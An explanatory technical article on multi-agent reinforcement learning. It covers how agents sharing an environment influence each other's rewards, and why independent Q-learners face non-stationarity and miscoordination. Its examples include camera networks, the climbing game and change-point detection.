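# Detecting mutual influences between learning agents that share an environment, and why single-agent reinforcement learning misses them

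## What a mutual influence is and how a learning agent is modelled

In reinforcement learning, a machine called an agent tries an action, receives a number called a reward, and over many tries comes to favour the actions that bring higher rewards. The classical theory deals with a single agent, but many real agents share an environment, and one agent's choices can then raise or lower another's rewards. Computer scientists call this effect a mutual influence. Detecting it means working out, from records of the agents' actions and rewards, which agents affect the rewards of which others.

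One example is a network of smart cameras, which have built-in computers, can pan (turn sideways), tilt and zoom, and exchange data with cameras nearby. In *Mutual Influences in Self-adaptive and Autonomously Learning Systems*, Rudolph (2020) gives such cameras the job of reconstructing passing objects in three dimensions, which requires simultaneous views from different angles. In each time step, the cameras therefore earn a reward of 1 for every object that at least two of them see. Suppose camera 1 points at two people walking past. It earns 2 if camera 2 also points at them and nothing if camera 2 has turned away, even though camera 1 has the same angle, zoom and people in view in both cases. Camera 1's best setting depends on what camera 2 is doing.

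Rudolph's simplest layout has three cameras. The areas that cameras 1 and 2 can observe overlap, while camera 3 is too far away for its area to overlap with either. This layout is a convenient test because we know beforehand that camera 2 influences camera 1 and camera 3 does not.

Whether a neighbour helps or hinders depends on the goal. *On the Detection of Mutual Influences and Their Consideration in Reinforcement Learning Processes* (Rudolph, Tomforde and Hähner, 2019) compares three goals for cameras. Covering as much ground as possible requires no overlap between their views, following a moving object requires overlap at a particular place and time, and reconstructing objects requires full overlap. An earlier experiment, in *A Mutual Influence-based Learning Algorithm* (Rudolph, Tomforde and Hähner, 2016), combined two goals by giving a reward of 1 for detecting a target that no camera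 had seen before and 2.5 for a target that several cameras watched together. A neighbour looking at the same spot can then reduce one kind of reward for a camera and increase the other. A designer therefore cannot simply build in a rule like "stay out of your neighbour's view". It makes more sense to find out first whether the neighbour's settings matter, and then let the agent learn whether they help or hinder.

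Rudolph defines a mutual influence as an effect on the quality of one system's outcome that originates in the actions and configuration of other autonomous systems. The word "mutual" is a little misleading, because it means that the source is another autonomous system (as opposed to the weather or the lighting), not that the effect runs both ways. In a factory where workpieces travel from one station to the next, the drill chosen at the first station may determine how well the second one does, while nothing at the second station changes the first one's result.

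Direct influences come from messages or negotiation, as when one camera sends another a request to take over a person leaving its view. They are fairly easy to observe because the exchange leaves a trace. Indirect influences pass through the environment, along a path that the agents themselves cannot perceive. If two cameras have overlapping views, for example, camera 1 receives no notice when camera 2 turns, but its reward changes for no reason it can observe. Rudolph and Tomforde (2016), in *A Taxonomy for Organic Computing Systems regarding Mutual Influences*, instead use the terms "explicit" and "implicit", based on what a designer can see at first sight. The two distinctions can differ, because an engineer with a floor plan can immediately see an overlap that the cameras cannot perceive. The agent's perception is the relevant criterion when the agent has to adapt by itself.

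Rudolph and Tomforde also sort influences by how far away they originate, whether they act immediately or after a delay, and whether one agent can exert them alone. For example, two robot arms that hold a workpiece jointly influence a third arm that drills it. In the camera network, the influences are near and immediate, which makes it one of the easier cases.

### Why designers cannot list the influences in advance

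An alternative to detecting influences is to have engineers list them, but the list would be long. In a network of 100 cameras, roughly the largest test system that Rudolph reports, each camera's reward could depend on any of three settings on each of the 99 other cameras. That gives 29,700 possible influences across the network. Most of them will be absent, and an engineer with a map and enough time could rule those out.

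The harder problem is that the list would go out of date. *An Organic Computing Perspective on Self-Improving System Interweaving at Runtime* (Tomforde, Rudolph and colleagues, 2016) describes technical systems that join and split over the years while their parts change behaviour. Any two of them that touch the same part of the environment, or the same group of users, can influence each other even if nobody planned a connection. Often nobody has authority over all of them or knows them all in detail. In the German railways, for example, deregulation left one company managing the tracks and others running the trains. A company that wins a contract for regional services normally founds a new subsidiary, which then has to fit into the whole system for some 10 to 15 years.

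Tomforde and colleagues support the point with examples of failures. In 2007 a Windows update made a great many computers restart at about the same time. Skype's telephone network ran partly on its users' machines, so it lost capacity just as a flood of log-in requests arrived, and its services were down for about two days. In 2009 routine maintenance at one of Google's European data centres triggered a cascade in which a rule for keeping data geographically close to its owner overloaded one data centre after another, and Gmail was unavailable for about 150 minutes. The Gmail failure happened inside a single company, so common ownership doesn't guarantee that anybody sees the coupling. Both cases are good evidence that hidden influences exist and can do serious damage, but neither involved agents learning from rewards, so they don't show how learners respond to such influences.

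### The model of a single learner

The standard model of one learning agent is the Markov decision process. It has four parts:

- a set S of states the environment can be in;
- a set A of actions the agent can take;
- a transition function T, which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function r, which gives the number the agent receives for that transition.

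At each discrete time step, the agent observes the state, takes an action, receives a reward and enters a new state. For their learning experiments, Rudolph and colleagues limited a camera to 12 pan angles, 3 tilt angles and 2 zoom levels, which gives 72 states. At each step the camera can raise, lower or keep each of these three settings, which gives 27 actions.

The agent looks for a policy, a rule that picks an action for each state, and wants the one with the highest expected total of discounted rewards:

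r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps after the first counts for about a third of its full value.

Q-learning is a widely used method for finding such a policy. The agent keeps a table of action values, or Q-values, with one entry for each pair of state and action. Each entry is its current estimate of the long-term reward from taking that action in that state. For the cut-down camera the table has 72 × 27 = 1,944 entries. After every step the agent corrects one of them:

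Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here s is the state the agent was in, a is the action it took, r is the reward it then received, and s′ is the state it reached. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest entry in the table for the new state, over all actions a′ available there. The learning rate α, above 0 and at most 1, sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. The expression in brackets is what the step turned out to be worth minus what the agent had expected.

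The camera experiments use α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. If the old estimate is 2, the reward is 1 and the best entry for the new state is 3, then the step was worth 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. The surprise is 3.7 − 2 = 1.7, so the estimate rises by 0.1 × 1.7, from 2 to 2.17.

An agent that always took the action with the highest Q-value might settle on the first action that did tolerably well and never try a better one, so it needs to explore. Under the common ε-greedy rule, the agent picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest Q-value. With ε = 0.1, one step in ten is random on average. The random steps lose some reward in the short run, but without them large parts of the table would stay at their starting values.

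For a single agent, the method's estimates are guaranteed to converge to the correct values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and blends new experience into old estimates slowly enough. *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Littman, 1994) summarises this result. The guarantee also requires the model's assumption that the environment is stationary, meaning that T and r do not change over time.

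### Several learners in one environment

A Markov decision process assumes that the environment is stationary, and other agents can break this assumption. Littman points out that the model can only treat a second agent as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. The 72 states in the camera's table describe its own pan, tilt and zoom. No entry depends on where the neighbour is pointing, so the same estimate combines rewards from steps with the neighbour's help and steps without it. A separate problem arises when several such independent learners adapt at once, each ignoring the others.

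The Markov game extends this model to n agents. It keeps the set of states but gives each agent its own set of actions, A₁ to Aₙ, and its own reward function, r₁ to rₙ. The next state and each agent's reward now depend on the current state and the actions of all the agents. Each agent tries to maximise its own discounted total reward. With one agent, a Markov game is a Markov decision process, and with a single state it is a payoff table like the one for rock, paper, scissors. The idea came from game theory, and Littman's paper introduced it to machine learning, according to his later *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*. Many writers call it a "stochastic game", including Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) in their textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

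Markov games differ in how the agents' rewards relate. If all agents receive the same reward, the game is fully cooperative. If the rewards always add up to zero, so that one agent's gain is another's loss, the game is fully competitive. All other games are mixed.

In a Markov game, agent B influences agent A if A's reward depends on what B does. The model allows for every such dependence but does not specify which ones exist. To avoid missing any, an agent could learn a value for every combination of all agents' states and actions. For three simplified cameras, that table would have 1,944 × 1,944 × 1,944 entries, more than seven billion, and for camera 1, entries that differ only in what the distant camera 3 does would be redundant. Detection is useful in practice because an agent that knows which neighbours matter can take account of those and ignore the rest.

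### Configurations and local rewards

To look for influences, an agent needs a description of what the others are doing that holds for many kinds of machine. Rudolph uses the configuration, meaning the settings an agent currently holds. Each configuration has components, and the set of all possible combinations is the agent's configuration space. For agent i with m components this is the product

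Cᵢ = cᵢ₁ × cᵢ₂ × … × cᵢₘ

A network router might have two settings: a timeout of any length from 0 to 100 seconds and a buffer of any whole number of kilobytes from 1 to 16. Its configuration space contains every pairing of a timeout with a buffer size, and "30 seconds, 8 kilobytes" is one configuration. A second router may have the same two settings, but each router controls only its own. A camera's configuration space has three components: pan, tilt and zoom.

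Configurations resemble the actions of reinforcement learning, except that they must be absolute, such as a pan angle of 90 degrees or a buffer size of 8 kilobytes. Actions are often relative, such as "turn left" or "increase the buffer". The camera network needs absolute values because camera 1's reward depends on where camera 2 points, and a log entry of "turned left" reveals that direction only if camera 2's previous direction is also known.

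The second component is the local reward, the number an agent uses to judge its own success. For the router, it might be throughput, the amount of data it passes on in a given time. The reward may come from the environment or be assigned by a person. Each agent should have its own reward. If all the agents share a single score, the same analysis can still show which of them affect the overall result, but not which agents affect which others.

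### Where the problem was posed

The detection problem in this form comes from organic computing, a research programme that aims to give technical systems "life-like" properties (*Organic Computing in the Spotlight*, 2017). In practice, this means building machines that organise and adapt themselves. Such machines have to identify which others to adapt to. *An Online Influence Detection Algorithm for Organic Computing Systems* (Rudolph, Tomforde and colleagues, 2015), presented at a conference in Porto in March 2015, proposed identifying them with statistics that measure how strongly two variables are associated. That September, *A Mutual Influence Detection Algorithm for Systems with Local Performance Measurement* (Rudolph, Tomforde and colleagues, 2015) set out the model of configurations and local rewards that the later papers keep. This line of research continued through to Rudolph's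 2020 dissertation.

Rudolph and colleagues set four requirements for a solution:

- **Runtime capability.** The method must work while the systems are in operation, since new devices from other makers and owners appear after the design is finished.
- **Heterogeneity.** It must cope with systems that differ in scale, in kind and above all in ownership, which limits how far one system can inspect or control another.
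- **Compatibility.** It must handle machines that have been in service for over a decade, including ones that cannot cooperate, never adapt, or adapt by some other technique.
- **Autonomy.** A system must be able to decide for itself which influences to address, without costly human maintenance.

Under these conditions, an agent cannot count on reading another agent's program, Q-values or rewards, and cannot assume that the other agent learns at all. It can use only its own reward and the settings that other agents hold, and the detection method measures the association between the two.

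Rudolph and Tomforde concede that a potential influence cannot be detected without any communication, though Rudolph allows an outside observer to supply the settings instead of the system itself. An observer can easily do this for an old traffic light, because anyone can see its colour. But if another company's server reports nothing about its settings, its influence cannot be detected, however much it affects its neighbours.

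## Why reinforcement learning fails when other agents are treated as part of the environment

A pricing algorithm that responds to its own sales and ignores its rivals is an independent learner. The usual justification is that other agents are just another part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, concludes that this argument is exactly right while the other agents keep their policies fixed, but wrong once they learn too.

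### The environment that one learner sees

Take a Markov game with two agents that both observe the state s. Agent 2's policy π₂ gives the probability π₂(a₂ | s) that it takes action a₂ in that state. Let r₁(s, a₁, a₂) be agent 1's expected reward when the agents take actions a₁ and a₂, and let T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) be the probability that they then reach state s′. Agent 1 does not record a₂. What it experiences after choosing a₁ is therefore an average over everything agent 2 might do, in which each possibility counts in proportion to its probability:

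r̄₁(s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) × r₁(s, a₁, a₂)

T̄₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) × T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂)

Both sums run over agent 2's actions. With three or more agents, they run over all combinations of the other agents' actions, and the weight of a combination is the product of the individual probabilities.

While π₂ stays the same, r̄₁ and T̄₁ are ordinary reward and transition functions. Agent 1 then faces a Markov decision process, and Q-learning has its usual guarantee of converging to the policy that earns the most against this particular partner. But when agent 2 changes its policy, r̄₁ and T̄₁ also change, even though the rules of the Markov game stay the same. The guarantee requires both functions to be constant, so it no longer applies. If agent 1 is also learning, agent 2 loses its guarantee in the same way. Learning may still succeed, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

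Agent 2's learning does not affect agent 1 if neither r₁ nor T depends on a₂. We can then take r₁ and T out of the sums, and the remaining weights add up to 1 whatever agent 2's policy is. For the same reason, the distant camera 3 can change its behaviour any number of times without affecting camera 1. Only agents that influence a learner's rewards or transitions can make the environment non-stationary for it.

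This derivation makes agent 1's problem easier by assuming that it observes the whole state. The simplified camera observes only its own settings, so it averages over its neighbour's positions too. Even a neighbour with a fixed policy can then cause problems, because where it points now depends on where it pointed before. In *Distributed Influence-Augmented Local Simulators for Parallel MARL in Large Networked Systems*, Suau, He and colleagues (2022) describe a learner among fixed partners as facing a problem with a hidden state that includes everything the other agents have seen and done.

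### Two cameras and two doors

Suppose two cameras each watch one of two doors, A or B. Both receive a reward of 1 if they watch the same door and 0 otherwise. Each round stands alone, so there is only one state, and camera 1 needs two action values. After each round, it adds α × (r − Q) to the value of the door it chose. If camera 2 watches door A with probability p, the averaging formula gives an expected reward of p for door A and 1 − p for door B.

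With p = 0.5, both doors are worth 0.5, so camera 1 has no reason to prefer either one. More rounds will not change this, because 0.5 is the correct average. Yet a camera that knew its partner's choice in advance would earn 1 every time. The average merges rounds when the partner is at door A with rounds when it is at door B. This problem arises even though camera 2's behaviour never changes. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) discusses the same game with a payoff of 10, where independent learners that choose at random end up with a value of 5 for both actions.

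How much reward camera 1 loses depends on how predictable its partner is. The best fixed choice earns the larger of p and 1 − p per round. Compared with a camera that knows its partner's choice, camera 1 loses only 0.1 per round at p = 0.9, but half of what it could earn at p = 0.5.

Recording the partner's choice is useful only if the information arrives before the agent chooses. Claus and Boutilier compared independent learners with joint action learners, which keep a separate value for every combination of actions. In the door game, a joint action learner soon learns that two cameras at door A earn 1 and that a split earns 0. But the cameras choose simultaneously, so it still has to weight those values by how often its partner picks each door. At p = 0.5, the expected value is again 0.5 for both doors. In Claus and Boutilier's experiment, averaged over 100 trials, joint action learners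 did only slightly better than independent ones. Real cameras are often easier to predict. A camera that turns one notch at a time will point close to where it pointed a moment ago, so its current configuration helps predict its next one.

A partner that changes causes a different fault. Suppose camera 2 has long watched door A with probability 0.9, and camera 1 has learned the correct values of 0.9 for door A and 0.1 for door B. Camera 2 then flips to watching door A with probability 0.1. Camera 1 uses a learning rate of 0.1 and ε = 0.1, so at first it chooses door A 95% of the time: 90% because A has the higher value and another 5% at random. Until it switches, its values after t rounds are on average

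Q(A) = 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.905ᵗ

Q(B) = 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.995ᵗ

The factor 0.905 is 1 − 0.1 × 0.95, and 0.995 is 1 − 0.1 × 0.05. The value of door B changes far more slowly because camera 1 seldom tries it. The two values cross after about 22 rounds. Until then, camera 1 earns about 0.14 per round. If it favoured door B and explored just as much, it would earn 0.86 per round, or about 16 points more over the 22 rounds.

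When the two values cross, both are just under 0.19. So Camera 1 leaves door A because A has become bad, and it has barely begun to learn that door B now yields 0.9.

With a constant learning rate, camera 1 can follow a changing partner, though its values never quite settle. The convergence guarantee requires a rate that shrinks over time, as when the agent averages all its past rewards for each action, and this makes it adapt more slowly. If camera 1 had averaged its rewards this way for 1,000 rounds before the flip, it would need roughly another 1,000 rounds to switch.

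When both cameras learn, the changes in each one's behaviour can help them coordinate. Once one camera starts to favour door A, door A becomes more rewarding for the other, and when the other chooses it too, the first camera's preference grows stronger. Claus and Boutilier's independent learners coordinated quickly in this game, within the 50 rounds plotted, and settled on each of the two solutions in about half the trials.

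### How the learner's own past changes its environment

A learning partner's behaviour depends on its earlier experience, including what camera 1 did. Suppose camera 1 has watched door A for the last 50 rounds. Its partner has probably moved to door A by then, so watching door A gives camera 1 a reward of nearly 1. If camera 1 had spent those 50 rounds at door B, watching door A now would give it very little reward. The state and action are the same in both cases, and only the history differs. This violates the definition of a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

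*The world of Independent learners is not Markovian* (Laurent, Matignon and Le Fort-Piat, 2011) turned this familiar intuition into formal conditions and introduced concepts such as "divergent learning paths" and the observability of the effects of others' actions. Both matter in the door example because the two histories leave the partner with different policies, and camera 1's state doesn't show which policy the partner now has.

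In principle, the learner could correct its model by adding the missing information to the state. According to *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025), each agent would have to maintain a belief (a set of probabilities) about the joint state and the other agents' policies. This is difficult when agents cannot read each other's action values.

The problem is much easier to fix when the partner follows a fixed rule with a short memory. Suppose camera 2 always goes to the door that camera 1 watched in the previous round. If camera 1 chooses at random and keeps no record of its last choice, both doors appear to be worth 0.5, but if it includes that choice in its state, it can learn that repeating it always earns 1. Garrido-Merchán shows that a learner with any fixed, finite-memory partner faces an ordinary Markov decision process if the learner's state includes the contents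 of the partner's memory. A slightly wrong model of the partner's rule does limited damage, but the approach fails badly when the partner is also learning.

Training on stored data can make this problem worse. Many deep reinforcement learning systems, which use neural networks in place of a table, keep past steps in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. Old steps are as informative as new ones in a stationary environment, but when a partner is learning, they reflect a policy that the partner may have abandoned.

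Suppose camera 1 takes its values from the average rewards in a buffer of its last 1,000 rounds, and camera 2 flips from 0.9 to 0.1. A hundred rounds later, 900 of the stored rounds still predate the flip, and the stored rewards for door A average 0.82. The averages for the two doors become equal only after about 500 rounds, compared with 22 for the learner that used each round once. *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster et al., 2017) addresses this problem.

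The old rounds would remain useful if each entry also included camera 2's door. Two cameras at door A earn a reward of 1 both before and after the flip, so camera 1 would only have to relearn how often camera 2 goes there.

### Miscoordination in the climbing game

Early experiments with independent learners were encouraging. Tan (1993), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, and Sen, Sekaran and Hale (1994) both reported that such agents converged. Claus and Boutilier point out that neither paper considered whether the agents had converged to a good solution, or even to a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no agent can gain by changing its own choice alone. They devised small games in which this is easy to check. The best known is the climbing game, in which both agents receive the number in the cell they jointly select:

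| | Agent 1 plays a₀ | Agent 1 plays a₁ | Agent 1 plays a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 plays b₀ | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 2 plays b₁ | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 2 plays b₂ | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome is plainly 11. At the start, however, both agents explore at random, so each action's value tends towards the average of its column or row. For agent 1 the averages are:

- a₀: (11 − 30 + 0) / 3 = −6.33
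- a₁: (−30 + 7 + 0) / 3 = −7.67
- a₂: (0 + 6 + 5) / 3 = 3.67

For agent 2, b₀ averages −6.33, b₁ averages −5.67 and b₂ averages 1.67. Both agents therefore begin by favouring their third action, which earns them 5. While agent 1 stays with a₂, agent 2 discovers that b₁ gives a reward of 6 and switches to it. Agent 1 then does better with a₁, which gives a reward of 7 against b₁. Claus and Boutilier observed this sequence, and the agents stayed with a₁ and b₁.

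Neither agent can move the pair from 7 to 11 alone, because a₀ against b₁ gives a reward of −30. If agent 2 chooses only between b₀ and b₁, a₀ is agent 1's best action only when agent 2 picks b₀ more than about 77% of the time. A partner that has settled on b₁ and explores in one round out of ten will pick b₀ in about one round out of thirty. Garrido-Merchán calls this mechanism "relative overgeneralisation". Averaging over a partner's choices penalises the action needed for the best outcome, because that action has the worst results when the partner does something else.

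Claus and Boutilier argue that in repeated games with a shared reward, independent learners almost surely reach a Nash equilibrium if their learning rates and exploration decline suitably. The climbing game has two such equilibria, worth 7 and 11, so the learners could settle permanently on the worse one and earn 4 points less than possible in every round. Reaching an equilibrium can also take a long time, because agents take longer to discover each improvement as they explore less.

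Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, measured how often this happens. Plain Q-learning found the best outcome of the climbing game in 16% of 500 trials, even after they tuned its exploration for the best result. They also tested "hysteretic" Q-learning, which uses a high learning rate when a result is better than expected and a lower one when it is worse, so an agent that has once earned 11 is slow to abandon the action after a penalty. This version found the best outcome in every trial, as did an optimistic method that ignores worse-than-expected results.

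These remedies assume that bad results are the partner's fault. Matignon and colleagues also tested a climbing game in which one outcome gives either of two rewards with equal probability, averaging 7. The optimistic method's success rate dropped to 7%, because it bases an action's value on lucky results, while the hysteretic method's was 82%. When all the outcomes were random, the hysteretic method never succeeded, and the best method in the comparison reached 58%. An agent that could see its partner's action would not need to guess whether the partner or chance had caused a bad result.

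Success also depends heavily on how agents explore. In a related game with a penalty of 100 for miscoordination, Claus and Boutilier considered it virtually certain that learners would settle on an inferior outcome. Matignon and colleagues got plain Q-learning to find the best outcome in 97% of trials by tuning how fast exploration declined, but they found that changing a single setting could turn success into failure. A designer can do this tuning by running the game many times in simulation, but can't do the same for agents already operating among partners that other people own.

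Exploration becomes a larger problem as the number of agents grows. If each of n agents explores with probability ε, the chance that at least one explores in a given step is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.1, this is 19% for two agents and 65% for ten, and for 100 cameras it is practically certain. If only four neighbours influence a camera, the chance that at least one of them is exploring is only 34%.

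Newer methods have not eliminated the problem. Many systems now train with a centralised critic, a component that takes in the actions of all the agents and estimates how good they are. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the climbing game to illustrate that such a critic can leave the average policy update the same as for independent learners. The critic covers the whole payoff table, but each agent's update still averages over what its partner might do. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) found that an optimistic variant of PPO, a popular method that adjusts an agent's action probabilities directly, reached the best outcome, while the standard multi-agent version stopped at an inferior one. In the 25-round version of the game described in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020), the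 best possible total is 275. The optimistic variant achieved that total, and the other three methods compared got 150 or 175. *QSIM* (2026) still uses the climbing game as a hard test of whether a new algorithm can escape inferior solutions.

### Agents that fit only their training partners

Independent learners that do coordinate may have adapted so closely to each other's habits that they cannot work with anybody else. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) call this effect "joint policy correlation" and describe a simple test for it in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained several pairs of agents under conditions that differed only in the random seed, then had the first agent of each pair play with the second agent of every pair for 100 episodes per combination. They compared the average reward of agents that had trained together (D) with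 that of agents that had trained apart (O). The proportional loss from exchanging partners is (D − O) / D.

The agents played in small grid worlds of which they could see only the part around them. In laser tag, an agent earns a point by hitting the other twice with a beam of light, which sends the other back to a starting point. In gathering, agents collect apples, and in pathfind both earn a point once both have reached their destinations. The rewards below are totals for the two agents:

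| Game | Partners trained together | Partners trained apart | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, map "small2" | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
| Laser tag, map "small3" | 23.06 | 9.06 | 60.7% |
| Laser tag, map "small4" | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% |

For "small3", Lanctot and colleagues report a loss of 62.5%, but their two averages give 60.7%. The losses were larger on larger maps, where agents saw a smaller share of the map. An engineer who watched only the original pairs would not have seen these losses.

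Performance hardly dropped in the other two games, which Lanctot and colleagues attribute to these games not requiring coordination. Yet in one of them, pathfind, the agents influence each other very strongly, because neither earns anything until its partner arrives. Any partner that can find its way will do. The test measures how much an agent depends on its partner's particular habits, so it can miss an influence that all competent partners exert in the same way.

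Training against a wider range of behaviour reduces the reward that agents lose with unfamiliar partners. Lanctot and colleagues trained agents against mixtures of policies from several stages of learning, so that no agent could specialise in a single partner. The loss fell from 34.2% to 5.5% on "small2" and from 71.7% to 15% on "small4". These agents scored slightly less with their original partners than the independent learners had, but with unfamiliar partners on "small4" they earned 15.90, compared with the independent learners' 5.71. The method requires training all the agents together in a laboratory, so a machine cannot use it when it meets another company's system for the first time.

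### When independent learning succeeds

For some kinds of game, there are proofs that independent learning converges. The main class is that of Markov potential games, in which a single function Φ of all the agents' policies tracks every individual gain. Suppose agent 1 changes its policy from π₁ to π₁′ while the others keep theirs, written π₋₁. Its long-term reward V₁ must then change by exactly as much as Φ does:

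V₁(π₁′, π₋₁) − V₁(π₁, π₋₁) = Φ(π₁′, π₋₁) − Φ(π₁, π₋₁)

The same must hold for every other agent. All the agents are then increasing the same function, so they cannot cycle through the same policies if they take small enough steps. Garrido-Merchán reports that independent policy-gradient methods, which shift each agent's action probabilities towards higher reward, are guaranteed to converge in these games. He also considers independent learning sound in supermodular games, where the higher the other agents' actions are, the more an agent gains from raising its own.

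The guarantee does not ensure that agents reach the best joint outcome. Any game in which all agents share one reward, including the climbing game, is a potential game with the shared long-term reward as Φ. Independent learners in such a game can reach a point where no agent can improve the reward by changing only its own policy, even though the reward is far below the best possible.

If the agents' rewards conflict, even that is uncertain. Suppose an intruder takes the place of camera 2. If camera 1 and the intruder are at the same door, the camera earns 1 and the intruder loses 1. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed. If the camera starts to favour one door, the intruder learns to use the other, and then the camera learns to follow. The only equilibrium is for both to choose between the doors at random with equal probability. According to Garrido-Merchán, simple learning rules in games of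 this kind circle around the equilibrium without settling, although their average behaviour over time converges. For games with partly conflicting rewards, no known procedure reaches a Nash equilibrium in every case.

Independent learning has also done well in practice without a guarantee. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, tested independent PPO on battles in which each agent controls one unit of a team. It performed as well as or better than leading methods that learn joint values. They suggest that PPO may be robust to some forms of non-stationarity. This is plausible because PPO limits how far a single update can shift a policy, so an agent's partners change gradually. The benchmark is also easier for independent learners because the enemy units follow built-in rules and do not learn. In addition,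 agents are tested with the same partners they trained with, so the losses that Lanctot and colleagues found would not show up.

Suau and colleagues give a more general reason why a learning partner often does little harm. In their example of traffic lights across a city, other junctions affect an agent only through the cars that arrive on its incoming roads. Many policies at those junctions can produce the same arrivals, so the agent's environment can stay the same while its neighbours learn.

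The agent's best policy may stay the same even if the arrivals change. Suau and colleagues prove that it does if the gap in value between the best and second-best actions is more than twice as large as the change in the values. In the door example with p = 0.9, the gap is 0.8. If camera 2 shifts to p = 0.6, the values change by 0.3, and door A is still the right choice because 0.8 is more than twice 0.3. A flip to p = 0.1 changes the values by 0.8, which is too large for this guarantee to apply. The guarantee is weaker in long tasks because small effects can accumulate. The maximum change in the values from a given change in influence grows roughly with the square of the number of remaining steps, and is 55 times as large with ten steps left as with one.

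Suau and colleagues used this tolerance by giving each traffic-light agent its own simulator with a learned model of outside influences, and updating that model only occasionally. Between updates the simulated environment was slightly wrong but stationary, which partly relieved the problems caused by agents learning simultaneously.

An independent learner is therefore likely to do well if its partners settle down or change only in ways that leave its best action the same, if the agents can reach a good joint solution by each improving its own behaviour separately, and if it keeps the partners it trained with. It is likely to do badly if its partners keep reversing their behaviour, if their rewards oppose its own, or if any agent that moves first towards a better solution receives a large penalty. The learner cannot determine from its rewards alone which of these situations it is in. Matignon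 and colleagues point out that when the same action starts to bring different results, an independent learner cannot distinguish between a teammate changing its policy, a teammate exploring, and randomness in the environment.

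## Noticing from one's own rewards that other agents are adapting

An agent that sees only its own states, actions and rewards can still notice that an action has started to bring different results. But rewards also vary by chance, so a few bad rounds are weak evidence of a change. The agent needs a rule for deciding when a run of bad results is too long to attribute to chance.

### Adding up the shortfalls

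Suppose camera 1 always watches door A. Camera 2 joins it there 80% of the time, so the mean reward is 0.8. Then camera 2 starts choosing at random, and the mean falls to 0.5. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954, keeps a running total S of the shortfalls. S starts at 0, and after each round with reward r the camera updates it:

S ← max(0, S + 0.8 − r − 0.15)

The 0.8 is the normal mean, and the 0.15 is the slack, the average shortfall that the test tolerates. The camera raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold, here 5.

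A round without a reward adds 0.65 to S and a round with one subtracts 0.35. Before the change, the average change in S is −0.15 per round, but S cannot go below zero, so a long run of good rounds does not delay a later alarm. After the change, S rises by 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.15 per round on average, and the alarm comes after about 5 / 0.15 = 33 rounds.

With a threshold of 2, the alarm would come after only about 13 rounds. But when nothing had changed, the camera would get a false alarm about every 160 rounds, compared with fewer than one every 10,000 rounds at a threshold of 5. Because of the slack, S would still drift downwards if the mean fell only to 0.7, and the camera could take a very long time to detect the change.

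This version detects only falls in the mean reward. *A Change-Detection based Framework for Piecewise-stationary Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (2017) runs a second sum to detect rises, which an agent needs to notice that a partner has become more helpful. Neither sum detects a change that leaves the mean reward the same.

This example assumes that the camera's normal mean reward is known and that its own behaviour never changes. A learning agent has to estimate the mean, and its rewards also shift when it explores more or improves its policy. It can avoid mistaking these shifts for the effects of other agents' changes by comparing only rewards for the same action in the same state, but dividing the rewards among 1,944 table entries leaves few for each comparison.

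Choosing a threshold is hard. *What Changed?* (2026) tested several detectors on the errors of a classifier whose data changed halfway through. Page–Hinkley, a close relative of CUSUM, avoided false alarms on unchanging data only when its threshold was so high that it missed every change in one family of data.

Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested detection on two agents that learn together. A "speaker" sees the colour of a target and sends a message, a "listener" moves towards one of several landmarks, and both receive the same reward. After 20,000 episodes, the experimenters changed which landmark earned the reward. Their detector averages the total rewards of the last eight episodes, measures how sharply that average is moving, and tests whether recent movements differ from earlier ones. They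 compared it with two simpler versions, in three runs each:

| Detector | Delay in episodes | Alarms before the change | Extra alarms afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 251 | 11 | 11 |
| Average only | 104 | 298 | 286 |
| Unprocessed rewards | 18,424 (one run of three) | 0 | 0 |

The fastest version is almost useless because an engineer could not pick out the real alarm among hundreds. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva count every alarm before the change as false, but the agents were learning then, so some of these alarms may have reflected real changes in a partner's behaviour. The researchers changed the task, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method detects a partner that switches policy.

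### Keeping a model for each situation

After an alarm, an agent can discard what it has learned and start again. *DAL* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds a change detector to any learning algorithm designed for a stationary problem with a single state. However, if camera 2 alternates between two policies, starting again forces camera 1 to relearn the same things after every switch.

Hidden-mode Markov decision processes, which Choi, Yeung and Zhang introduced in 1999, model an environment that switches among a small number of modes, each with its own fixed transition and reward functions. Only one mode is active at a time, and the agent has to infer which one from its experience. In this model, switches between modes do not depend on what the agent does, so it suits a partner that switches behavior on a fixed schedule better than one that responds to the agent. The designer also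 has to fix the number of modes in advance, and computing the best policy is very hard in general.

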